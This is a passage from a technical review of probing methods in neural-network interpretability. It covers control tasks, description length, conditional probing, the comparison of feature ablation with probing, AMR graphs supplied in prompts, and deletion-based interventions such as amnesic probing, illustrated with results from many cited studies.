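On ELMo's word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7 percent on parts of speech and 96.3 percent on Hewitt and Liang's random tags, so accuracy wrongly suggests that the vectors encode random tags better than real ones. The variational code needed 163,000 bits for the real tags and 267,000 for the random ones. Accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order for eight of ten probe designs, while code length did so for none. Code length also varied less when only the random seed changed. With one seed, accuracy was higher for ELMo's lower layer (97.48 versus 97.31 percent), and with another it was higher for the upper layer (97.48 versus 97.38 percent).

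Researchers who use description length still have to choose a family of probes to search, as Hewitt and colleagues point out. But description length may indicate which features a model will come to depend on. Belinkov cites work by Lovering and colleagues in which models were more likely to make predictions consistent with a feature if the feature had a short description length. This is a correlation, but studies of plain probe accuracy have often failed to find one.

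### Separating what the layer adds from what the word gives away

Subtracting a baseline score can also mislead. A layer might encode part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Such words are a minority, so a probe on this layer would score below a probe on the word vectors. Subtracting the word-vector score would then give a negative number, even though the layer contains exactly the information that the word vectors lack.

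Hewitt and colleagues introduced conditional probing, which gives two probes the same baseline, the word vector B. One probe receives B with zeros in place of the hidden state R, and the other receives both B and R. The result is the difference between their scores. This is feature ablation applied to the probe, with the hidden state as the added input and the part of speech as the output to predict.

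Conditional probing changed conclusions about where models keep parts of speech. In RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT with twelve layers above its word vectors, ordinary baseline subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available in the word vectors fades, while what the network worked out from context remains readable in much deeper layers. In ELMo, the lower layer's lead over the upper one shrank from 0.04 bits to 0.02. This settles most of the puzzle that selectivity had raised about ELMo's layers. The lower layer is slightly better, but about half its apparent advantage came from information already in the word vectors.

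The correction made little difference for named entities (such as people and places) or for sentiment, where the trend across layers stayed the same.

### What high accuracy shows

None of these refinements connects the probe to the model's output. The position network makes the problem exact. Call the two numbers in its last hidden state a, for the position of the gap, and b, for prior mention. The pronoun's score is:

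score = 2a − 1 + 0 × b

Suppose Dₚ contains all four combinations of a and b equally often. A linear probe that outputs 1 whenever b − 0.5 is above zero predicts b correctly every time. It passes every test in this section because it beats the baselines, needs only one weight, and has a tiny description length. But the network's choices match b only half the time, and b never affects the score.

Real networks rarely store a feature in its own number. Suppose the network stores the same information as h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b. The score is now h₁ + h₂ − 1, so both numbers have a weight of 1, and a researcher looking for zero weights would find none. A linear probe still recovers b perfectly, as half of h₁ − h₂. But b still has no effect on the score, because raising it by 1 adds 1 to h₁ and subtracts 1 from h₂, and the changes cancel.

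The same applies on a larger scale. If the last hidden state has 1,000 numbers and the network chooses between two options by comparing weighted sums of them, its choice depends on only one combination of those numbers. A probe can also read information from the other 999 independent directions, which don't affect the choice. Training doesn't necessarily remove that information, because the correction to the weights that produce b is multiplied by b's output weight, so it is zero as long as that weight is zero.

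High accuracy on new texts, well above suitable baselines, therefore shows that a probe of a given kind can recover the feature from that layer. Later layers could use the feature if they can read it in that form. Whether they do depends on f, and the probe's score does not measure that.

### What low accuracy shows

A probe can score low even when the hidden state contains the feature in a useful form, although some early papers took a low score to mean that it does not. The probe may be too simple. A linear probe cannot fully read a feature that combines two numbers as in the XOR task, while a probe with a small hidden layer can. The researcher may also have chosen the wrong layer, or the hidden state of the wrong word. Labeling errors can lower the score too. If annotators mislabel a tenth of the test texts, a probe that reads prior mention perfectly will score 90 percent. The annotators'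 definition of a mention may also differ from the one the network uses, for example on whether "the baker" counts as a mention of Anna Keller.

These explanations are hard to tell apart in the case of syntax. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of 147 probing studies, finds higher accuracy for parts of speech and agreement than for negation and hierarchical structure. Parts of speech, the test case in most of the disputes above, are therefore an easy case.

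In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) examined where probes for sentence structure go wrong. They trained structural probes on the hidden states of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. Each probe learns a linear transformation of the hidden states to make the squared distance between two words match the number of grammatical links between them. They then joined the words of each sentence into a tree by the shortest connections and compared the trees with parses by human annotators.

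The probes did far better than simple baselines, but their accuracy fell as linked words got further apart and as the structure got deeper. In constructed sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", three words between the subject and verb reduced accuracy on that link by about 40 points. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the probes tended to attach the verb to the cat as well as the mouse. The predictability of the words made little difference to accuracy, so the probes were not simply measuring predictability.

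Diego-Simón and colleagues offer several explanations. Most links in the probes' training sentences join neighbouring words, which would teach a probe to favour short links. The models may encode syntax in a form that no linear probe can read, or they may get the structure wrong. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. A 7-billion-parameter model rarely writes as if it had confused the mouse with the cat, so the errors in the short sentences more likely come from the probe than from the model, but this is a guess from the model's behaviour that the probe's results can't confirm.

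Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, compared probe scores with behaviour. They trained three kinds of syntactic probe on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, then tested the models on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Across the models, the structural probe's score explained about 5 percent of the variation in BLiMP accuracy, and the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.117).

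For four difficult sets of pairs, Agarwal and colleagues also checked sentence by sentence whether the probe had found the link that matters, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the four sets, the probe and the model succeeded or failed together in only 40 to 60 percent of cases for most models, close to the 50 percent expected from two unrelated coin flips. One type of grammar, the agreement of words like "himself" with the person they refer to, showed a significant correlation across models. But a control probe trained on word meanings also predicted success on one of the grammatical tasks, so Agarwal and colleagues treat that correlation as probably spurious.

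Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probing "does not at all" predict performance on such tests, which is somewhat stronger than their data support. With 32 models, a modest relationship could easily fail to reach statistical significance, and all the models are small by the standards of 2026. The sentence-level mismatch is harder to dismiss, but it could arise either because the model does not use the structure that the probe detects or because it uses structure that the probe does not detect. Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on the hidden states, so they could not tell which.

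## Experiments that ran both methods

Feature ablation measures how much a feature improves predictions of the task's answer. A probe measures how well the hidden states predict the feature itself. As before, X is the text, Z the feature, Y the correct answer and R a hidden state of a network trained on X alone:

gain = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z)

probe result = H(Z) − H(Z | R)

Each H is the lowest log loss that a limited family of predictors can reach, and the two lines can use different families. The first line does not include the hidden state, and the second does not include the answer. Neither result determines the other, so both are worth having.

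To apply both methods to one feature, researchers have to probe the network they trained on the text alone, because a probe of the network that also received the feature could simply pick up the labels they supplied.

### The four possible outcomes

The table gives the most natural reading of each combination.

| | A probe can read the feature | A probe does no better than its baseline |
|---|---|---|
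| Supplying the feature helps | The network has only an imperfect version of the feature, or fails to use it | The network lacks knowledge that the task needs |
| Supplying the feature doesn't help | The network already has the feature, so the extra input is redundant | The feature doesn't matter for the task |

Each of these interpretations has alternatives. If a probe can read the feature but supplying it doesn't help, the feature may be useless for the task and present only as a by-product, like verb tense in the experiment by Ravichander and colleagues. The position and mention networks also give this result on one-person biographies, although only the mention network uses prior mention.

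If supplying the feature improves performance but the probe doesn't detect it, the probe may have been too simple or attached to the wrong layer. The improvement may also come from the extra weights, or from labels that reveal the answer.

When supplying a feature helps a network even though a probe can already read it, the network's own encoding of the feature may contain errors that the supplied labels correct. Or later layers may be unable to read the feature in the form that the probe can. The new input may also help for another reason, such as making the training texts harder to memorise.

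A feature may still matter even if neither method shows an effect. It may be useful only together with another feature that is missing, or the network may rely on a substitute, such as the position of the gap.

Both results are also matters of degree, and they can rank features in opposite orders. Suppose a network always acts on its own inferred version of a feature, and supplying the exact label corrects every error. Then:

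gain = share of texts where the network infers the feature wrongly × accuracy lost on those texts

Suppose the network infers prior mention correctly in 90 percent of texts, and a wrong value lowers accuracy by 30 points. Supplying the label then gains 0.10 × 30 = 3 points. If the network infers another feature correctly in only 60 percent of texts, but a wrong value lowers accuracy by just 2 points, supplying that label gains 0.40 × 2 = 0.8 points. Supplying prior mention helps more even though the network already encodes it better. A probe score can't show which missing knowledge is worth adding, because it doesn't measure how much an error lowers accuracy.

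### Adding parses to pretrained models

The best-known experiments that used both methods date from 2019 to 2021. Their models are tiny by current standards, so the numerical results are only of historical interest, but the designs still show what comparing the two methods can establish.

In *Shallow Syntax in Deep Water*, Swayamdipta, Peters and colleagues (2019) added phrase chunks to the input of networks for four tasks. Phrase chunks are short, labelled pieces of a sentence that don't overlap. In "The old baker has sold the shop", they are a noun phrase, a verb phrase and another noun phrase. A separate program produced the chunks. The researchers tested them both in networks that had no pretrained language model and in networks built on a transformer version of ELMo. Sentiment is scored by accuracy and the other three tasks by F1, which combines the share of the network's answers that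 are right with the share of right answers that it finds.

| Task | No ELMo | No ELMo, with chunks | ELMo | ELMo, with chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 88.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 | 91.6 |
| Fine-grained named entities | 78.5 | 78.9 | 85.7 | 85.9 |
| Parsing | 88.9 | 90.8 | 94.1 | 94.3 |
| Sentiment | 51.6 | 51.1 | 53.0 | 52.6 |

Parsing is the only task where chunks helped much, which makes sense because about half the phrases in a full parse match a chunk exactly. Chunks raised the parsing score by 1.9 points without ELMo and by 0.2 with it. Those gains removed 17 percent and 3 percent of the shortfall from a perfect score, so the drop is not only because a parser scoring 94 has less room to improve.

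A linear probe on ELMo's frozen states predicted chunks with an F1 of 92.2. Swayamdipta and colleagues conclude that ELMo's ordinary training had already made the chunks largely redundant. I would rate their second piece of evidence for this above the small gain. They trained another version of the language model that received chunks during pretraining. The probe predicted chunks from its states with an F1 of 96.9, but parsing, the task that should have benefited most, stayed at 94.1. Since neither way of supplying the chunks helped, an unsuitable input format is also a less likely explanation.

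Neither result shows that the parser uses the chunks in ELMo's states. It may build its phrases from other information, such as which words depend on which, which would make chunks redundant whether or not it used them. A smaller problem is that the program that produced the chunk labels had trained on many of the parser's training sentences, so its labels were probably more accurate there than on the test sentences. A parser could learn to rely on them too much, but that would reduce the gain with or without ELMo, so it doesn't easily explain the contrast.

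Wu, Peng and Smith (2020), in *Infusing Finetuning with Semantic Dependencies*, used a probe to predict which feature would help. They compared grammatical structure with semantic graphs, which link words according to who does what. In "Anna wants to sell the bakery", a semantic graph can link Anna to "sell" as well as to "wants", since she would be the one selling. For each kind of structure, they trained a linear probe on RoBERTa's frozen states. As an upper bound, they also trained a full parser that could adjust RoBERTa's weights.

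The probe scored 81.7 on grammatical structure, 13.5 points below the ceiling of 95.2, and 70.7 on semantic graphs, 23.5 points below the ceiling of 94.2. Part of the difference between these gaps may arise because the program assembled the grammatical links into a valid tree, which can repair some of a weak probe's errors, but chose the semantic links one by one.

Wu and colleagues predicted from this that semantic graphs would help RoBERTa more than grammatical ones. They added a graph-reading component on top of RoBERTa and tested it on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. The average score rose from 86.4 to 87.0 with semantic graphs and to 86.7 with grammatical ones, a 0.3-point difference in the direction they predicted.

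The grammatical version is a useful control because the graph component adds between 3 and 118 million weights to a model with 125 million. It limits how much of the 0.6-point gain can be attributed specifically to semantics. The pattern of improvements is better evidence that the content of the graphs mattered. On two types of trick question, where two sentences share most of their words but one doesn't follow from the other, accuracy rose from 68.1 to 71.0 percent and from 25.8 to 29.5 percent. The model got slightly worse on questions that depend on knowledge of the world, which the graphs don't contain.

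The gain was also larger when there was less training data. With 392,000 examples of one task, the graphs raised accuracy from 87.7 to 87.9 percent, and with 392 examples they raised it from 58.7 to 61.2. One would expect this if RoBERTa can learn the relevant structure, or a good substitute, from enough examples.

A variant of the system used the graphs only in training and received plain text at test time. It averaged 86.7, so about half the gain remained. The graphs therefore helped partly by steering RoBERTa towards better weights, and at most about half the gain measured by feature ablation came from information the network used when it answered.

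Results for the larger version of RoBERTa complicate the link between the two methods. Its probe scores were lower than the smaller version's, at 77.7 for grammar and 67.7 for semantics, though its ceilings were about the same and its GLUE average was higher, at 88.7. Semantic graphs helped both versions by about 0.6 points, but they should have helped the larger one more if a wider gap between probe and ceiling meant a greater need for the feature.

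### Probe scores and task scores that move apart

Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020), in *Probing Linguistic Features of Sentence-Level Representations in Neural Relation Extraction*, found a case in which performance rose while a feature became harder to read from the networks' representations. In relation extraction, a network has to name the relation between two marked entities in a sentence, such as one company being a subsidiary of the other. The type of each entity is a strong clue, since only a person can have a spouse. The researchers trained networks on the original sentences and on masked ones, where a label such as "subject, person" replaced each entity's name.

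Masking raised the F1 of a convolutional network, which detects short patterns of neighbouring words, from 55.9 to 59.5. But the accuracy of a probe for the second entity's type fell from 85.8 to 60.9 percent. (Always guessing the most common type gives 33.5 percent.) The drop is odd because masking puts the type directly into the input.

Masking also removes the entities' names, so the network can't memorise that a particular company was a subsidiary in the training data. Alt and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to this. Most of it came from finding relations that the network had previously missed, as one would expect if the unmasked network had tied its answers to particular names. They suggest that masking also shifts the network's focus from the entities to the surrounding words. In support of this, the score of a probe for the distance between the two entities dropped from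 88.1 to 58.3 percent.

The network may discard a clue as useful as the type because it uses the clue early and then no longer needs it. The probe reads a single list of numbers that summarises the whole sentence. By the time the network produces that list, it may have combined "person" with the words around it into evidence for a particular relation. Also, in almost 80 percent of the sentences, the correct answer is that the entities have none of the listed relations, and the exact type often won't matter for that. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but if it is correct, the network could rely heavily on the type despite the low probe score.

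For the four outcomes, the relevant probe score is the unmasked network's 85.8. The network encoded the type well and still did 3.6 points better on the masked sentences. That doesn't make the type an exception to redundancy, because the gain combines the effects of adding types and removing names. A cleaner experiment would include a third network that receives both names and types.

Task performance and probe accuracy diverged even more in other networks in the study. With masking and ELMo, a self-attention network (which uses the mechanism that transformers use to combine information from different words) reached an F1 of 66.6, close to the best result of 66.9. But the probe for the second entity's type scored 44.4 percent on this network, lower than the 47.6 percent it scored on a plain sum of the word vectors. In contrast, adding ELMo to the unmasked convolutional network raised both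 F1, from 55.9 to 58.8, and probe accuracy, from 85.8 to 90.2 percent. An improvement on the task is therefore weak evidence of whether probe accuracy will rise or fall.

Chen and colleagues applied the two methods to different models in their pronoun experiments, though the results seem at first to show the methods agreeing. They probed networks that choose the form of a reference, looking for eight features, including whether the person or thing has been mentioned before and whether it is the subject of its sentence. To find out which features matter for the choice, they trained a separate model on the labelled features and measured how much its performance dropped when they scrambled each one. This model, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees.

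Prior mention and syntactic position mattered most for XGBoost, and the probes predicted both well. For a network with attention that chose among four forms, the probe's average F1 across the possible values was 87.8 for prior mention, compared with 46.5 for always guessing the more common value. For syntactic position, the scores were 88.0 and 38.0, respectively.

Two measures of prominence, how prominent an entity is in its text and how often it appears in the whole collection of texts, ranked third and fourth in importance for XGBoost, but the probes decoded them much less well. Another feature, whether the entity is the subject and has already been mentioned in the text, was the least important for XGBoost, although the probe decoded it with an F1 of 86.3. The feature was redundant because XGBoost already had both facts separately.

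Chen and colleagues advise caution about this comparison because they measured importance on XGBoost but probed neural networks. I think this warning matters more than the agreement between the two methods. On the four-way choice, XGBoost had an F1 of 51.6, while the neural networks scored between 62 and 65. XGBoost misclassified 63 percent of descriptions (such as "the president") as names, compared with 20 percent for one of the networks. Models that make such different mistakes probably don't depend on the same features to the same extent. Scrambling a feature is also a different test from retraining without it. To run both methods on one model, the researchers would have had to give the neural network prior mention as a feature and retrain it.

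The BERT results show how much the data can affect the relation between probe and task performance. Adding BERT to one of the networks raised the probe's F1 for prior mention from 84.1 to 90.6 but lowered the network's own F1 from 65.0 to 62.2. The texts averaged only 1.4 sentences, and about 85 percent of the references were first mentions, so information about earlier mentions seldom helped.

In *Assessing Neural Referential Form Selectors on a Realistic Multilingual Dataset*, Chen, Same and van Deemter (2022) repeated the experiment on longer texts, in which 43 percent of references were first mentions. In English, BERT now raised the probe's F1 for prior mention from 63.4 to 85.7 and the network's F1 on its task from 62.4 to 74.6. The probe and the task agreed once the texts made prior mention useful for the task. But the researchers also changed the input. The earlier networks received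 each entity as a single fixed tag, which made repeated mentions easy to detect, while the later ones received the ordinary words of its name. That change probably made prior mention harder to detect without BERT.

### Adding semantic graphs to a prompt

Researchers often give current language models the extra feature as text in the prompt. Most of the recent experiments use Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a graph notation that shows who does what to whom in a sentence and omits style and most grammar. A parser computes the graph from the sentence alone.

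In *Can LLMs Interpret and Leverage Structured Linguistic Representations?*, Raut, Zhu and Pacheco (2025) gave such graphs to three models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. With three worked examples in the prompt, adding the graph to a short passage lowered Llama 3.1's F1 on questions about the passage from 59 to 52. The model scored 48 with the graph alone, so it could read the notation to some extent.

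A loss of this size would be surprising in ordinary feature ablation. A network trained with a useless input can learn to give it a weight near zero, but a fixed model can't adjust its weights to ignore useless text in a prompt. A negative result from a prompt may therefore only mean that the extra text interfered with the task. In a 2024 experiment by Jin and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also did worse on average with AMR in the prompt.

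AMR graphs helped Llama 3.1 summarise dialogues. Without worked examples, the similarity between its summaries and human ones rose from 66 to 76 percent. The two smaller or older models didn't benefit. Raut and colleagues call their summarisation results strong evidence that AMR helps larger and newer models draw information from long texts, but their other results make me doubt that. With worked examples in the prompt, the uncertainty ranges with and without the graph overlapped. After some training on the task, the model scored 75 percent without graphs and 76 with them. If a few examples can replace most of the graph's contribution, the graph may mainly have shown the model what kind of summary to write. A graph with scrambled links would have been a good control, but the experiment compared only text alone, the graph alone, and both together.

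A feature has more room to help when it is closer to the task's answer, as chunks are to parsing. Semantic role labelling, the task of marking who did what to whom, is similarly close to grammar. Youm, Jones and Dorr (2026), in *Revisiting Semantic Role Labeling*, added grammatical cues to language models' input for this task and found that the cues mainly made the structure of the answers more stable.

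The most thorough recent test both adds graphs and checks what information the model already has. In *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on nine tasks involving single sentences or sentence pairs, with and without AMR graphs in the prompt. Training on these prompts gave the models a chance to learn to use or ignore the graphs. Two of the 36 comparisons were statistically significant, one in favour of the graphs and one against. Chance alone would produce about two at the usual 5 percent threshold.

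Zhang and colleagues had reported large gains from semantic graphs on the same tasks in 2025. On SNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, their Llama model had an F1 of 35.5 with text alone and 54.9 with the graphs. Nguyen and colleagues got 90.9 and 91.3. BERT, a far older and smaller model, reaches about 91 percent accuracy, so something was probably wrong with Zhang and colleagues' text-only baseline, which would explain their large gain.

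Nguyen and colleagues also tested two other explanations for their null result. One was that the models were already near the best possible score, so the researchers added four harder tasks with longer inputs. The graphs still gave no consistent benefit. The other was that the models couldn't process AMR, so the researchers first trained some of the models to turn graphs back into sentences, but this didn't help either.

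Then they tested whether the graphs contained anything the models lacked. For each of 178 sentences, they had another language model describe the relations in the sentence's graph in plain English. They used perplexity to measure how well Llama and Qwen could predict these descriptions. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones.

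Llama's perplexity was 4.42 when it was given only the sentence, 3.64 when it was also given the graph, and 3.72 when it was given the sentence and a list of the graph's labels without the relations between them. The labels alone therefore account for about 90 percent of the improvement. They may have primed the model for the wording of the descriptions without adding new information about who did what.

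The descriptions were written from the graphs, so a model that could read a graph and didn't already know the relations should have predicted them much more easily with the graph than with the list. For the models that had learned to turn graphs into sentences, the graph made almost no difference. Llama's perplexity was 4.20 with the graph and 4.24 with the list, and Qwen's was 3.79 with both. Both halves of the experiment suggest that the graphs added little to what the models already knew. However, the test for existing knowledge used the models' predictions rather than a probe of their hidden states, which makes it closer to asking the model a question.

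### Asking a model and probing it

*Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (Da Ros, Di Gaspero and Roitero, 2025) directly compares a behavioural measure, asking the model for a feature, with probing its hidden states for the same feature. This isn't feature ablation, because the researchers didn't supply the feature. They used five models with 3 to 120 billion parameters and 1,341 instances of four classic optimisation problems. One of these, graph colouring, requires colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour.

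One experiment compared asking each model for properties of an instance, such as its number of links or average number of links per point, with training probes to predict the same properties from the model's last layer. An answer from either method counted as correct if it was within 1 percent of the true value.

When a property was written in the input, the models nearly always reported it correctly. They had much more difficulty with averages and other properties that need a calculation. For these, the probes were often more accurate than the models' own answers, but in other cases the answers were as good or better, and neither method was better overall. Classifiers that used the models' hidden states to predict which algorithm would solve an instance best were about as accurate as classifiers that used expert-designed features.

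The Llama models usually gave a number, even if it was wrong, while the gpt-oss models often declined to answer the hard questions. Asking for a short explanation first made the 3-billion-parameter model's answers worse and the 70-billion-parameter model's answers better. A model's answer therefore depends on how the question is worded and how readily the model guesses, as well as on what it has worked out.

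Da Ros and colleagues warn that reading a feature with a probe does not prove that the model computed it. One of their instances has 100 points and 1,902 links, and both numbers appear in its first line. The average number of links per point is 2 × 1,902 / 100 = 38.04. If the hidden state merely preserves the two written numbers, a flexible probe can succeed by learning to approximate the division itself.

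The two methods also examined different hidden states. When the researchers asked a question, the model read it along with the instance and could calculate in response. For the probes, the model read the instance without a question. A model that calculates an average only when asked could therefore answer correctly even if the probe couldn't find the average in its hidden states.

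## How to test whether encoded knowledge is used

An intervention tests whether a network uses what it encodes by editing the hidden state while keeping the input and the weights the same, so that any change in the output comes from the edit. Neither a gain nor a probe score can settle the question, because neither tests what the later layers do with the information. However, it is hard to make an edit that changes only one feature.

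### Deleting a direction

The most common edit starts from a linear probe. The probe's weights define a direction w in the space of hidden states, and its prediction depends only on how far a state lies along that direction. If w has length 1, researchers can delete it from a hidden state h like this:

h′ = h − (h · w) w

Here h · w is the sum of the products of matching numbers in h and w. The edited state h′ has no component along w and is otherwise unchanged.

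In the earlier encoding, h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b, where a is the position of the gap and b is prior mention. If a and b vary independently in the probe's training texts, the probe reads b from the difference between h₁ and h₂. Deleting the probe's direction leaves both numbers equal to a. The position network's score is h₁ + h₂ − 1, or 2a − 1, which the edit doesn't change, so its answers stay the same. The mention network's score is h₁ − h₂ − 1, or 2b − 1. The edit fixes this score at −1, so the network writes the name every time. The edit therefore distinguishes the two networks even on the one-person biographies, where feature ablation and probing could not.

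### Amnesic probing

In a real network, deleting one direction often leaves enough information for a new probe to detect the same feature. Elazar and colleagues, who introduced amnesic probing, therefore kept deleting directions until linear probes could no longer detect it. The procedure has six steps.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the feature from the hidden states.
2. Project out the directions that the classifier uses.
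3. Train a new classifier on what remains and project out its directions too. Continue until a classifier scores within one point of always guessing the most common label. This loop is called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP.
4. Feed the cleaned states to the rest of the model and measure its accuracy on its own task.
5. Do the same after removing an equal number of random directions.
6. Add the correct value of the feature to the cleaned states, retrain the output step, and check whether accuracy recovers.

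Step 5 is necessary because removing many directions can damage the model regardless of what they encode. Step 6 checks whether losing this particular feature can explain the damage.

The table gives the results for BERT's final hidden states, which have 768 numbers each. BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was 94 percent. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

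| Feature | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after random removal | Word accuracy after feature removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named-entity type | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
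| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that all of these features except phrase boundaries matter for word prediction. The evidence is strong for parts of speech but weak for grammatical relations, because the researchers had removed 738 of 768 directions, and removing that many at random did nearly as much damage. When they repeated the experiment with the target word masked, accuracy fell from 57.0 to 4.7 percent whether they removed grammatical relations or random directions, so by their own rule this result is not evidence that the model uses grammatical relations.

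The kinds of mistakes BERT made are more informative than how many it made. With the target word masked, removing part-of-speech information (12 labels) cut accuracy from 78 to 4 percent on conjunctions and from 82 to 17 percent on determiners (words like "the"), but only from 43 to 34 percent on nouns. In one sentence, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after. One would expect these mistakes if BERT uses part of speech to decide what kind of word belongs in the gap.

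INLP removes only the information a linear classifier can find, and later layers can sometimes restore that information. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words unmasked, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points.

INLP can also remove more than necessary. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares it with mean projection and LEACE, which are more precise. Mean projection removes the direction between the average hidden states of differently labelled examples, and LEACE is designed to make the smallest change that keeps linear classifiers from using the hidden states to predict the labels. In two of three cases, removing random directions hurt the model's task performance more than INLP did. This never happened with the other two methods, and performance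 also recovered better with them when the researchers supplied the correct labels.

### Backup copies

Suppose a network's last hidden state has two units, and both have the value b, which is 1 if the text has mentioned the person and −1 if it has not. The network adds the two units, then writes a pronoun if the sum is positive and the person's name if it is negative.

| Edit | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|
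| None | 2b | Correct |
| Delete either unit | b | Correct |
| Delete both units | 0 | No preference |
| Reverse both units | −2b | Reversed |

Prior mention determines every answer, but deleting either unit alone doesn't change any of them. A researcher who tested only single deletions would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use prior mention.

Two checks would reveal the mistake. First, a new probe trained after the deletion would still recover b perfectly from the other unit. Second, the sum would shrink from 2b to b. If the network converted the sum to a probability with the standard logistic function, the probability of the right answer would fall from 88 to 73 percent.

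The result also depends on which copies the probe uses. If a probe weights both units equally, deleting its direction removes both copies. A probe that uses only the first unit is just as accurate, but deleting its direction leaves the second copy intact. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) describes a worse case, in which the probe learns one copy and the model uses only the other. The paper addresses this with dropout probes, which are trained with random parts of the hidden state blanked out so that they learn every copy.

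In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) found that information could still be recovered after deleting a probe's direction in nearly every network tested. Jiang trained five kinds of four-layer network to keep track of something as they read a sequence. One task was to track parity (whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even), another was to combine a series of rearrangements of three objects, and a third was to track how deeply brackets are nested. After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the edited states. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's.

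A network that loses little accuracy when one direction is deleted may still use the information, though researchers often take such a small loss to mean that it doesn't. On parity and rearrangements, deleting one direction reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9 percent. Jiang then ran INLP, removing up to 100 of the 128 directions in a layer, and in nine of the ten combinations of network and task, the networks lost between 78 and 98 percent of their above-chance accuracy. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4 percent.

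The clearest of these results is for parity in Mamba-2, a network that updates a running state as it reads. After an average of 66 deletions, a new probe scored 51.7 percent, where guessing gives 50. The network lost 97 percent of its above-chance accuracy, while random deletions had no effect on it. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, lost almost as much, but a probe could still decode parity with 86 percent accuracy. The deletions had evidently disrupted how the LSTM read its state but left parity in it. In one run of the original Mamba, a new probe scored 51 percent after 23 deletions, but the network still solved the task. Parity may have remained there in a form that linear probes can't decode.

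Jiang argues that deleting one direction can't show whether a network needs a quantity, whatever the size of the effect. When the question is whether the network uses the quantity, this objection applies mainly to small effects. On the bracket task, deleting one direction reduced the transformer's accuracy by close to a third, while deleting random directions with similar variation had almost no effect. The transformer must have been using something along that direction, even if another copy of it could have worked as well.

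*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) applies this kind of check to a probe for truth. Deleting up to eight directions at layer 24 left truth readable with a score of 0.91 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect. Because the deletion did not remove the information, the paper does not conclude from the model's unchanged behaviour whether the model uses it.

The same problem affects Rodrigues and Kang's results in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026). They studied a 27-million-parameter model that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two hidden states, a slow high-level one and a fast low-level one. Linear probes predicted with 88 percent accuracy whether a Sudoku cell broke the row rule, and with 92 to 96 percent accuracy whether a route through a maze was valid. Deleting the probes' directions had about the same effect as deleting random ones. But setting the whole high-level state to zero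 throughout a run lowered accuracy on Sudoku cells by 19.3 points, so the model does rely on that state.

Rodrigues and Kang also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Removing the 50 most active components lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 points, compared with 3.4 points for 50 random ones. They conclude that the computation is spread across the hidden state and that the probe directions have no special causal role. Deleting single directions does not justify the second conclusion, because a network that stored rule violations in many overlapping copies would give the same results.

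Some parts of a model are backups that take over only after another part is deleted. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers delete one attention layer of a language model, another layer contributes more. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation in several models, though it was imperfect and noisy. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews a well-studied case in which deleting the attention heads that copy a name into the answer activates backup heads and weakens other heads that normally suppress the name. When other parts compensate, the loss of accuracy understates what the deleted part contributed in a normal run. Researchers can check for compensation by measuring how the contributions of other parts change, and by deleting the backups as well.

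Redundancy may also explain why deleting selective neurons often has little effect. A neuron here is a single number in a hidden state, and a selective neuron responds strongly to one class of input, such as pictures of dogs, and weakly to the rest. Probes therefore tend to rank selective neurons as important. *Much Easier Said Than Done* reports that deleting highly selective neurons from four image-recognition networks reduced performance slightly at most. Selectivity and average activity together predicted the damage better than selectivity alone.

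Other studies of selective neurons disagree, and *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests this may be because they delete one neuron at a time. It also points out that better accuracy on other classes can hide a loss on the class the neuron responds to. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) adds that deleting single neurons can't show whether selectivity itself helps a network. A more direct test is to penalise selectivity during training and measure how well the network performs.

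Shifting a neuron's value can reveal that a model uses it even when setting it to zero does not. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) studied a multilingual version of BERT with 768 neurons per hidden state. In most of their tests, they could set about 400 neurons in layer 2 to zero without changing the predicted words. They then shifted neurons from values typical of one grammatical gender towards values typical of the other. Shifting 50 neurons in layer 2 for Spanish caused errors in 49 percent of predictions, and in 37 percent the model gave the right word in the wrong gender. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero caused errors in 1 percent, and none of these was the right word in the wrong gender.

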